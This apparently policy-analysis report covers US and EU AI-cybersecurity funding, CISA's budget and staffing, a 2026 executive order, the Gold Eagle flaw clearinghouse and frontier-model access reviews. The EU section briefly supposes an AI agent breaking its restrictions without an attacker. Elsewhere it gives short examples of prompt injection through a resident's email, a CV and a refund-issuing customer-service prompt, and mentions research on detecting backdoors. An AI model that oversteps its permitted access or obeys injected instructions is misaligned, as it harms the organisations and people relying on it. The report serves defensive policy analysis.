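In June 2026, a coalition including the state chief information officers' association and the National League of Cities asked the Senate for $300 million. Quinlan describes this as a one-year request, while SC Media calls it annual funding. Both say it roughly matches past levels, although it is 20 percent above CBO's average. Technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, arguing that federal money helps smaller governments defend against faster, AI-powered attacks (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

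The Senate Appropriations Committee finished releasing its draft spending bills for fiscal 2027 on 16 November, according to NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026), but the drafts provide no money to states unless they become law.

### What the earlier grants achieved

GAO reviewed the programme and found that the department had provided nearly $172 million to 33 states and territories, according to the House committee's summary. The money paid for almost 840 projects, averaging about $205,000 each. Recipients wrote security policies, hired contractors, introduced multifactor authentication and replaced old equipment. Officials who took part generally liked the programme.

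This is good evidence that the money reached practical projects, and most of the examples are basic work that security specialists recommend. It is much weaker evidence that the grants made anyone safer, because the officials who praised the programme also benefited from it, and counting projects does not measure whether attackers breached fewer local governments. A better evaluation would compare how often similar towns with and without grant-funded protections suffered serious incidents.

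There is clearer evidence that state and local governments need help. In a 2024 survey by Deloitte and the state chief information officers' association, more than a third of state security chiefs had no dedicated cybersecurity budget. The security company Sophos put the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack on a state or local government at $2.83 million in 2024, up from $1.21 million the year before. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, so its figures deserve some caution, but even a tenth of that cost would strain a small town's budget.

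Quinlan reports that the federal government has meanwhile partly defunded an information-sharing centre that gave free monitoring and other services to 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators. If Congress provided the full $300 million and states divided 80 percent of it equally among that many organisations, each would get about $13,000 a year, which would not pay for one security employee, let alone an AI specialist.

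### AI conditions and towns without basic protections

The small amount of money available for each town is a strong argument against requiring every applicant to do extensive work on AI security. A town whose staff log in to the water plant with a shared password should fix that before it writes a policy on data poisoning. More conditions would also favour towns that already have staff to handle the paperwork.

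AI makes basic security measures more urgent. Multifactor authentication, for instance, would have helped more against the low-skilled attacker in GAO's case study than any AI-specific protection. The PILLAR Act is therefore right to tie its financial reward to multifactor authentication, which is also easier for an auditor to verify than most AI protections.

Local governments are buying AI as well as being targeted with it. The committee mentions uses in detecting fraud, delivering services and supporting the police. An AI assistant with access to benefit records creates risks that a second login step does not address, such as prompt injection through a resident's email. Restricting the assistant's access when the town first installs it is also likely to be cheaper than doing so after other systems depend on it.

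The best compromise would be to attach AI conditions to the purchase rather than the applicant. If a town used grant money to buy an AI agent, it would have to give the agent its own account, limit which records the agent could open, and require a person to approve payments or deletions. A town that bought no AI would face no extra requirements. The state could test common products once and share the results, and this work could count towards the 80 percent of grant money that has to reach local governments.

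The PILLAR Act would need little change to allow this, because it already bans products that conflict with CISA guidance. CISA would have to write guidance that a town clerk could apply, and the Senate would have to pass the bill. Congress would also have to fund the grants, because the ban only restricts how towns spend federal money.

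## US public money for research, training and agency staff

Congress also funds AI security without going through the states. It pays for scholarships, research, and the staff of the agencies that write and apply the rules. Most of these budgets cover cybersecurity or science in general, so it is hard to tell how much goes to securing AI. In the table, NSF is the National Science Foundation, which funds university research and education.

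| Item | Amount | Stage reached | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberAICorps scholarships (NSF) | Up to $2.5 million for each of 14 universities | Awarded, July 2026 | Securing AI and AI for cyber defence |
| NIST workforce grants | More than $1.7 million | Awarded, September 2026 | Cybersecurity in general |
| CISA, fiscal 2026 | $2.605 billion | Appropriated | Mostly cybersecurity in general |
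| CISA, fiscal 2027 | $2.487 billion | Requested | Mostly cybersecurity in general |
| NSF, fiscal 2027 | $8.8 billion | Senate committee draft | Science in general, including some of both |
| NIST, fiscal 2027 | $1.1 billion | Senate committee draft | Standards and measurement, including securing AI |
| Section 2(e) of the June 2026 executive order | None | Instruction to look for existing money | AI for cyber defence |
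| AI Cyber Defense Act | $100 million over 2027–2031 | Bill that would authorise the money | AI for cyber defence |

All the 2027 figures are provisional. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft bills for these agencies on 12 November, and the agencies depend on stopgap funding until Congress passes final versions.

### Scholarships

The scholarships come closest to money set aside for securing AI. NSF's CyberCorps programme had long paid for cybersecurity degrees in return for a period of government work. In 2026 NSF renamed the programme CyberAICorps and widened it. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, defines "CyberAI" as both the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems.

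Universities must choose one of two focus areas. In the "Cyber" area, students take at least four cybersecurity courses and two AI courses, and learn to use AI in security work. In the "AI" area, students take at least four AI courses and two cybersecurity courses, and learn to protect AI systems. This design is better than a single budget line for "AI and cybersecurity" because anyone who knew each university's choice could see how the money was split.

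NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities, on 28 July 2026. Only two of the project titles, from the University of Central Florida and Vanderbilt University, refer to secure AI. Five describe cybersecurity workers or scholars who are "AI-enabled", "AI-augmented" or similar. Titles are a crude guide to what students will learn, but they suggest most of the first round is about using AI for defence.

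NSF's announcement gives no total. Michigan Technological University received $1.9 million for 11 two-year scholarships (Fournier, 2026, *Michigan Technological University receives $1.9 million NSF award*), or about $173,000 per student. If the other 13 awards were similar, the first round would cost about $27 million and train roughly 150 people, most of whom would not graduate before 2028. NSF expects to support up to 25 projects a year if it has the funds, including smaller grants of up to $500,000 for new courses and teaching methods.

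Graduates must work on AI or cybersecurity for a government body for at least as long as they held the scholarship, or repay it. The programme therefore depends on government bodies hiring. Between September 2024 and March 2026, CISA alone lost about seven times as many people as this round would train.

NIST also pays for training, on a much smaller scale. In September NIST (2026) awarded more than $1.7 million for cybersecurity workforce projects in eight states, including internships and apprenticeships. The nine awards, of up to $200,000 each (gHale, *Grants Awarded to Develop Cyber Workforce*, 2026), address the general shortage of security staff.

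### Research, NIST and its AI centre

Federal research agencies have paid for work on both securing AI models and using AI for cyber defence. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called GARD to protect models from inputs designed to fool them. Its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, IARPA, ran TrojAI to develop ways to detect backdoors in trained models. For cyber defence, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 with a $4 million first prize for a system that finds and repairs software flaws by itself.

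Larger budgets are much less informative about AI security. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of one of the November drafts, lists $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST. It gives AI, quantum science and advanced manufacturing as reasons for the money but doesn't divide the money among them. NIST also runs laboratories in fields as varied as fire research and neutron science, so it could receive the full $1.1 billion and still lack the staff to finish the Cyber AI Profile. Its timetable for the control overlays already depends on available resources.

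The same is true of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models and works with their developers on security. In fiscal 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed it up to $10 million, enough for four maximum-size CyberAICorps awards. The committee's 2027 summary has no separate figure for the centre.

Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) shows CISA's research budget rising from less than $1 million in 2025 to $44 million in the Department of Homeland Security's 2027 request. The increase comes from moving research on weapons of mass destruction into CISA from another office, rather than from a major investment in new defences. The department's science directorate requested $15 million more for research than it had for 2026, largely for projects on cybersecurity, infrastructure and resilience.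 But the department wanted to cut $33 million from its AI Corps and related development staff, who help it build and use AI.

### What section 2(e) of the June order did

Section 2(e) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did not create a new grant programme. It gave OMB 30 days to "determine whether any Federal grant programs have available and relevant funding" for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". OMB had to work with the National Cyber Director and CISA.

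The section did not create a grant programme or provide any money. A president cannot appropriate funds, and the order is "subject to the availability of appropriations". OMB had until 2 July to answer, but the order did not require it to publish its answer or redirect any money it found.

Money counts as available only if the agency has not already spent or promised it, and as relevant only if Congress provided it for a purpose that fits. For example, an NSF programme for computer security research might be able to favour proposals for AI that finds software flaws, but a grant for mapping flood risks could not pay for them. Even a positive answer would not have increased total spending, because any grant to a developer of AI tools would have left less for the programme's other applicants.

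"AI vulnerability detection" could mean finding flaws in AI systems or using AI to find flaws in any system. The second reading is much more likely, because the surrounding provisions are about defending computer systems with better tools. A researcher who wants to test chatbots for prompt injection could argue for the first reading, but probably should not count on that argument succeeding.

Section 2(f) gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme, but it too provided no money.

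### The AI Cyber Defense Act

The AI Cyber Defense Act (H.R. 10519) would go further than the order by authorising a specific sum. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill on 21 September 2026 with two Republican and two other Democratic sponsors. He was responding to a series of attacks on water facilities, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026).

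CISA would buy access to AI models and offer it free to operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the models to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. It would also offer them technical help. Non-profit, publicly owned, rural and small organisations would have priority. Gottheimer argues that many communities cannot afford to have a frontier model analyse their systems. The White House's cyber office had recently announced a similar test programme in Texas, but critics pointed out that it had no significant budget and relied on companies volunteering their services.

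The bill would authorise $100 million for 2027 to 2031, an average of $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Like the PILLAR Act, the bill will expire in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and bills introduced so late in a Congress rarely pass both.

The technical help is important because a list of flaws is of little use to a water utility with nobody to fix them. But the bill is about using AI to secure infrastructure, and the description of its purpose does not mention securing the models themselves. A model with access to a utility's network and a list of its weaknesses would be a very attractive target. CISA ought to limit what the model can do there and store its findings where an attacker who fools the model cannot reach them.

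### CISA's budget and staff

CISA would run that pilot, and it also writes the guidance that the PILLAR Act would make binding on grant purchases. Its workforce has shrunk by a third since 2024. The table's figures come from the Congressional Research Service, except the 2026 positions, which are from Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Budget | Funded positions | Staff in post |
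|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About the same as 2025 | 3,732 | 3,395 |
| 2025 | $2.873 billion | 3,732 | 3,178 |
| 2026 | $2.605 billion ($2.378 billion requested) | 2,649 requested | 2,285 in March |
| 2027 request | $2.487 billion | 2,865 | – |

For 2025, Congress largely continued the previous year's budget, which is why the first two years are so similar. For 2026, it gave CISA $227 million more than the administration had requested. The January agreement behind that budget included $20 million to hire for "critical positions", Federal News Network reported.

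News reports give very different figures for the proposed 2027 cut to CISA's budget. The White House's budget summary put it at $707 million, which is the total of programme cuts. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains that transfers and other adjustments reduce the net cut to about $360 million. According to Congressional Research Service figures, the request is $386 million below the 2025 budget but only $118 million below the 2026 budget, which Congress passed four weeks after the request came out. The $118 million figure is the best guide to how much CISA would lose from 2026 to 2027.

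The request would remove 867 funded positions from CISA, but it would still fund 580 more people than the agency employed in March. Much of the staff reduction had already happened through layoffs and departures.

The administration says it wants CISA to return to its core mission of protecting federal networks and helping infrastructure operators defend themselves. It also wants to end "weaponization and waste" and accuses the agency of having been "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Seeks to Slash CISA Funding by $707 Million*. The accusation refers to CISA's work with technology companies against online misinformation during the 2020 election.

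Some of the cuts fit this explanation or have other reasonable grounds. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 301 of the positions were already vacant and that another 223 belonged to a chemical inspection programme whose legal authority had lapsed. The request also adds money for monitoring federal networks and for 53 coordinators to work with the states.

But the election security programme had only 14 staff, so ending it saves very little. Other cuts would affect CISA's core mission. The agency would lose $19.3 million for testing infrastructure operators' defences, which it expects to mean about 240 fewer penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. It would also lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. The administration has not explained how these cuts fit with its aim of refocusing the agency on helping infrastructure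 operators.

Critics also say the timing is bad. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, published shortly before the June order, former officials and industry sources say CISA is too weak to help utilities and banks prepare for AI-driven attacks. The agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. It also lacked initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that officials feared would make hacking much easier, though other agencies had it. Michael Daniel, the White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said CISA no longer had the "bench strength" to advise on how the threat was changing.

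The complaints are serious, and those about the missing AI officer and model access are specific enough to check. However, several of the critics used to run the government's cyber programmes, and Axios notes that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. The fall in staff also does not measure how much protection the country has lost. House Democrats implicitly accepted this in August, when they asked GAO to examine the cuts' effects and wrote that little was known about them (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026).

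The administration has since partly changed course. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised in June to refill about 600 jobs, which would bring CISA back to roughly the number of positions in the 2027 request. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, 2026). New recruits will take time to replace the lost experience, and the agency still has no permanent director. The White House had no nominee in sight on 2 November (Starks, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, 2026).

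### Should basic security come first?

With so little money available and many organisations still lacking basic protections, it is reasonable to ask whether any of it should go to AI-specific work. Evidence from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 strongly supports this objection. The centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but found that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new types of attack.

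This finding is a good reason to spend most operational money on basics. A utility that has not installed last year's updates needs someone to install them, and will gain little from a model that finds a hundred more flaws. The finding also undermines any claim that AI has made conventional defences obsolete.

But the centre was describing people who use AI to attack computer systems, so its finding does not show that the same practices protect AI systems from attack. Software updates and a second login step, for instance, do not stop prompt injection. Limiting an AI assistant's permissions is also good security practice, but someone has to work out which permissions matter, and the NIST overlays meant to explain this are unfinished.

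Research and training also have a different timescale. The centre's evidence covers attacks that have already happened, whereas a student who starts a CyberAICorps degree now will be defending systems from 2028. Utilities and towns already know how to take basic security measures, even if they cannot afford them, but nobody yet knows how to stop prompt injection reliably. A company that found a solution might not capture much of the benefit, so governments have the best reason to fund this kind of research.

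The two kinds of spending currently do not compete much because the AI-specific amounts are small. The $10 million that Congress allowed for NIST's AI centre in 2024 is about 0.4 percent of CISA's 2026 budget. Redirecting it would pay for around 120 penetration tests at roughly $80,000 each, the cost implied by CISA's figures.

The 2027 request is harder to defend on these grounds, since it would cut the basics. If Congress accepted the request and also funded the AI Cyber Defense Act in full, the government would spend an average of $20 million a year helping infrastructure operators use AI to find flaws, and $19.3 million a year less on sending people to test their defences. Some of the AI-assisted work might well be cheaper or more thorough than a human test. CISA should compare the two on the same utilities before it gives up human tests, which it already knows how to do.

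## Directives, information sharing and the division of work among US agencies

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 mostly tells agencies to strengthen the government's cyber defences, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and arrange early access to powerful AI models. A small part of it concerns the search for grant money. The order binds only those agencies, so AI developers, banks and utilities can decline to take part.

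The table lists the main tasks apart from funding and hiring. The due dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Section | Task | Responsible | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Unclear |
| 2(b) | Prioritise the defence of Pentagon systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | Unclear |
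| 2(c) | Issue directives to civilian agencies; expand AI-enabled defence tools; help others get access to tools and models | CISA | 2 July | A directive on patching, 10 June |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July | Gold Eagle, launched 14 July |
| 3(a) | Develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Classified |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework for government access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Finished but unpublished |
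| 4 | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | No date | Unclear |

Some of these instructions are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether CISA has issued a directive. But the White House text requires the Pentagon only to "prioritize" its cyber defence by "taking appropriate and expeditious action", and a memo to staff might be enough to comply.

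CISA had until 2 July to help rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get access to "covered frontier models" where appropriate, but the test that determines which models are covered was not due until 1 August.

### Three days to fix the worst flaws

On 4 June CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said a directive to implement the order was days away, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). On 10 June the agency issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which changes how civilian agencies decide which software flaws to fix first.

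CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of each fix on four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every flaw in the public CVE catalogue, so an agency mainly has to work out the first. Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that, for the most serious flaws, agencies have three calendar days to fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet. They can defer fixing low-risk flaws. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch (CISA, 2026).

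CISA issued the directive partly because attackers who use AI may need less time to exploit a flaw after its patch comes out, but the directive is not specifically about AI. It covers a bug in the server software behind an agency's chatbot as it would any other bug, and it doesn't help against prompt injection, which no patch reliably fixes. Daily Security Review's description of it as a "binding AI security directive" is therefore misleading.

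The directive exempts national security systems and certain systems that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies run. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," CISA's Chris Butera told AFCEA, a military technology association. CISA can only encourage states, utilities and the armed forces to follow the directive.

The directive will still affect some private companies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that checks cloud services for civilian agencies, is making its matching rules mandatory by 7 December. Companies that sell AI chat services through FedRAMP will have to follow them.

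CISA has already been setting very short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies two days to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

But a binding order does not guarantee compliance. Government auditors found that agencies had not taken mandatory steps to protect operational technology (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). A coalition wants CISA to issue a separate directive on operational technology. The patching directive also depends on CISA rating flaws quickly and accurately. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of flaws, was leaving.

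As well as patching, CISA must expand AI-enabled defence tools and help states and infrastructure operators get access to them under section 2(c). Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen insisted CISA was ready, although the staff who had left included AI security experts. In IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser to the security research firm, feared that the agency might build programmes that were "simply administratively complete" instead of effective.

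Access to a powerful model would probably not help a small hospital much by itself. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Jam Kraprayoon, who points out that the organisations most in need have tight budgets and small security teams. These organisations also need tools that fit their work, and technical staff to help install them.

### Gold Eagle

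The Treasury-led clearinghouse opened under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It is meant to solve a coordination problem. Ten companies might use AI to scan the same widely used software, find the same flaw and each report it to the maintainers, while other software goes unexamined.

In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws from many industries. It did not name the companies and open-source groups involved or give the number of flaws fixed. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a list of members or any results, so it is impossible to judge claims like Secretary Hegseth's that Gold Eagle is "the vanguard of America's cyber defense".

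The clearinghouse may also be short of money. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury did not specifically request funding for it in the 2027 budget.

### From discovery to patch

Suppose a bank's AI model finds a flaw in an open-source library that the bank's website uses to process uploaded files. A water utility's billing system uses the same library. The government has not published a detailed procedure for cases like this, but the order and the launch announcement describe the main stages.

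The first step, the bank's report of the flaw, is voluntary. The bank's lawyers may hesitate because a report could expose it to regulators or lawsuits, as a cybersecurity lawyer warns in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026). Treasury also houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, so a bank might reasonably want a written promise about who will see its report.

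Gold Eagle then checks whether anyone else has reported the flaw and whether it is real. AI tools can produce many wrong or trivial reports, so this stage could become a bottleneck. Next, Gold Eagle ranks the flaw. One that affects both banks and water utilities should rank highly, but Gold Eagle can only tell that it does if it knows who uses the library, and many organisations have no complete list of the components in their own software.

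The library's maintainers, who may be a handful of volunteers, then usually have to write the patch and test that it breaks nothing else. Gold Eagle can coordinate their work but cannot order them to do it. The day after Gold Eagle launched, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued guidance on handling and disclosing flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

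Finally, the bank and the utility have to install the patch. A civilian agency might have three days to do this, but CISA's directive sets no deadline for the utility, which may have nobody on its staff to do the work. This stage is also risky because publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

Gold Eagle can therefore save the most time in the middle of the process, by removing duplicates and deciding what matters most. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

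A collection of serious, unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that bank regulators defended their security practices to Congress on 1 December after a breach of a Treasury system. There is no public evidence that the breach involved Gold Eagle, but the breach is a good reason for Treasury to explain how it protects the clearinghouse's data.

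### Early access to covered frontier models

Section 3 of the order is about AI models that are unusually good at hacking. Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop a classified test of this ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The government helps choose these partners.

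Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The shorter period burdens developers less but leaves less time for testing. Theo Bearman, another researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, notes that outside evaluators working with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. He also wants independent evaluators to have a role, because government staff may be unable to keep up with the number of new models.

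Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies cannot use section 3 as the basis for a licence. But the clause does not stop Congress from requiring one or limit any other powers the administration has. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers aware of this may feel some pressure to accept a voluntary review.

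The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It does not plan to publish the framework, although the order does not classify it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials discussed the framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

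Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from anonymous sources. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define which abilities are state-of-the-art or what counts as a national security risk. During the review, companies would keep the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who used them.

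These storage rules are the closest the order has come to producing an AI security requirement, since they would help protect a model's weights from theft. But they reportedly apply only to models that a company volunteers, and only during the review, so they would not protect the weights afterward.

The review may also come too late. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, but the model involved in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was unreleased. When the order came out in June, O'Brien recommended that the NSA's test also cover models that companies use internally and never intend to release.

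The exclusion of open models is harder to assess. Nolan notes that it leaves out Chinese open models that worry US officials, but their developers would probably not have joined a voluntary American scheme. Leaving out American open models may be the larger loss, because reviewing a model before release is especially valuable when nobody can recall it afterward.

People with very different views on regulation have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable rules, argues that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome rules, sees a "de facto licensing regime" taking shape in secret. There are good reasons to keep the hacking test secret, since publishing it could teach attackers something or help a developer prepare a model to pass. Those reasons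 hardly apply to the rules on storage and access, and publishing these rules could help smaller developers prepare for a review.

### The missing centre for AI attacks

The administration's earlier AI Action Plan, from July 2025, dealt more directly with securing AI. It acknowledged that using AI in critical infrastructure exposes the AI itself to attack. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to write guidance on fixing flaws in AI systems and for CISA to update its incident response playbooks for AI. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also work with other departments to help developers protect their technology from theft and sabotage.

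The plan also recommended an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Existing centres each serve one sector, and this would be the first to serve all of them. In February 2026, Andersen described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be complete, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since.

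The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law sees the June order as carrying out the Action Plan and the National Cyber Strategy of March 2026. It says both documents treat AI as a national security capability, an economic asset and a critical infrastructure issue. The order's emphasis on giving operators access to security tools is also consistent with the March strategy. The Center thinks the clearinghouse mirrors the proposed AI-ISAC.

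Gold Eagle, however, deals with flaws in all kinds of software, whereas the AI-ISAC would share information about threats to AI security. If criminals discovered a prompt that made a popular AI customer-service agent issue refunds, an AI-ISAC could warn every company that used the agent, while Gold Eagle might have no patch to coordinate. The administration has therefore built the part of the system that uses AI for cyber defence before the part that would help organisations secure their AI.

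### How the agencies divide the work

The June order spreads responsibility across several agencies, and few of them can compel anyone outside government to act.

| Body | Main work | What it can require under these arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Directives; help for states and infrastructure operators; part of Gold Eagle and the model test | Civilian agencies must follow its directives |
| NSA | Part of the model test; advice on the clearinghouse | Its director decides which models are covered, but developers can refuse access |
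| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse; part of the model test and framework | Nothing from the companies that take part |
| National Cyber Director | Advice and coordination from the White House | Nothing directly |
| NIST | Advice on the model test; voluntary standards | Nothing directly |

NIST's role has changed the most. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the order, officials consult NIST, but the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The NSA knows far more about hacking, so this is a sensible choice for a test of hacking ability. But its conclusions will mostly be secret, so a hospital deciding whether to trust a model can learn more from a public standard.

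Shared responsibility also makes it harder to know whom to blame if the test fails. Treasury, the NSA and CISA have to set up the process together, so the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists who will be responsible for testing among its main questions about the order.

A separate document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help AI developers secure data centres and advanced AI technology. The help could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. The Congressional Research Service does not list CISA among the agencies for this work.

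### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reports that the task force will coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups.

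That description overlaps heavily with CISA's work, but the agency was missing from the announcement. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. CISA may be involved privately, but its public absence continues a pattern. Axios reported in May that the National Cyber Director's office was leading the calls with technology companies about Anthropic's Mythos model, and that CISA had a secondary role.

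There is a reasonable case for running this work from the White House. Treasury, the NSA and CISA belong to different departments, and none can give orders to the others. Central direction has also been much faster than NIST's work on the Cyber AI Profile. CISA issued its directive eight days after the order, and Gold Eagle opened within six weeks. The White House could also bring in classified expertise that CISA lacks. In November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented the administration's approach as a coordinated effort across government.

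A programme set up quickly may still fail to protect the organisations at risk, most of which are utilities, hospitals and local governments. CISA is the agency that has established relationships with them through its field advisers and penetration tests, and experts told Geller that the task force could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators without CISA. An industry source had already complained to Axios that companies no longer knew whom to share threat intelligence with, partly because of CISA's staff cuts, and the new task force gives them one more possible contact.

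The cuts also weaken the argument that the White House has to bypass CISA because the agency lacks capacity, since the administration caused much of the shortage. Rebuilding CISA would probably be faster than having a small White House team replace the agency's relationships with thousands of operators. The White House is well placed to settle disputes between departments and decide which threats come first. But a water utility that finds an AI agent in its network needs to know whom to call at any hour, and for now CISA is still the most sensible choice.

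## AI security in European Union cybersecurity law and funding

Most of the American rules apply only to federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients, but the European Union has written AI security into laws that bind any company selling in its market. A company that breaks these laws can be fined or lose the right to sell its product, whereas NIST's profile is voluntary.

Three EU laws matter most for AI security. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software. Both mainly bind the companies that make these products. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers providers of important services, such as hospitals, power companies and cloud providers, which mostly depend on these products rather than make them.

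### What each law requires

The AI Act's main security provision is Article 15, which applies to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or is itself such a product.

*Article 15*, published in full by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but an attacker who hides instructions in a CV is trying to alter a system's output.

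The article is much less precise about how much protection is enough. It requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but sets no threshold. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph on benchmarks does not mention cybersecurity. The conference paper *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how these provisions apply to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity matters for agents because the cybersecurity paragraph is about outsiders. An agent that breaks its restrictions without an attacker would fall more naturally under robustness, which covers errors and faults.

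The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware, software and any remote processing the product needs to function. It requires makers to assess security risks, check components from other companies and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If an app sends requests to its maker's AI model on a remote server, the Act covers both the app and the server side. It may not cover a service that customers use only through a web browser, which is a significant gap because many companies sell AI that way.

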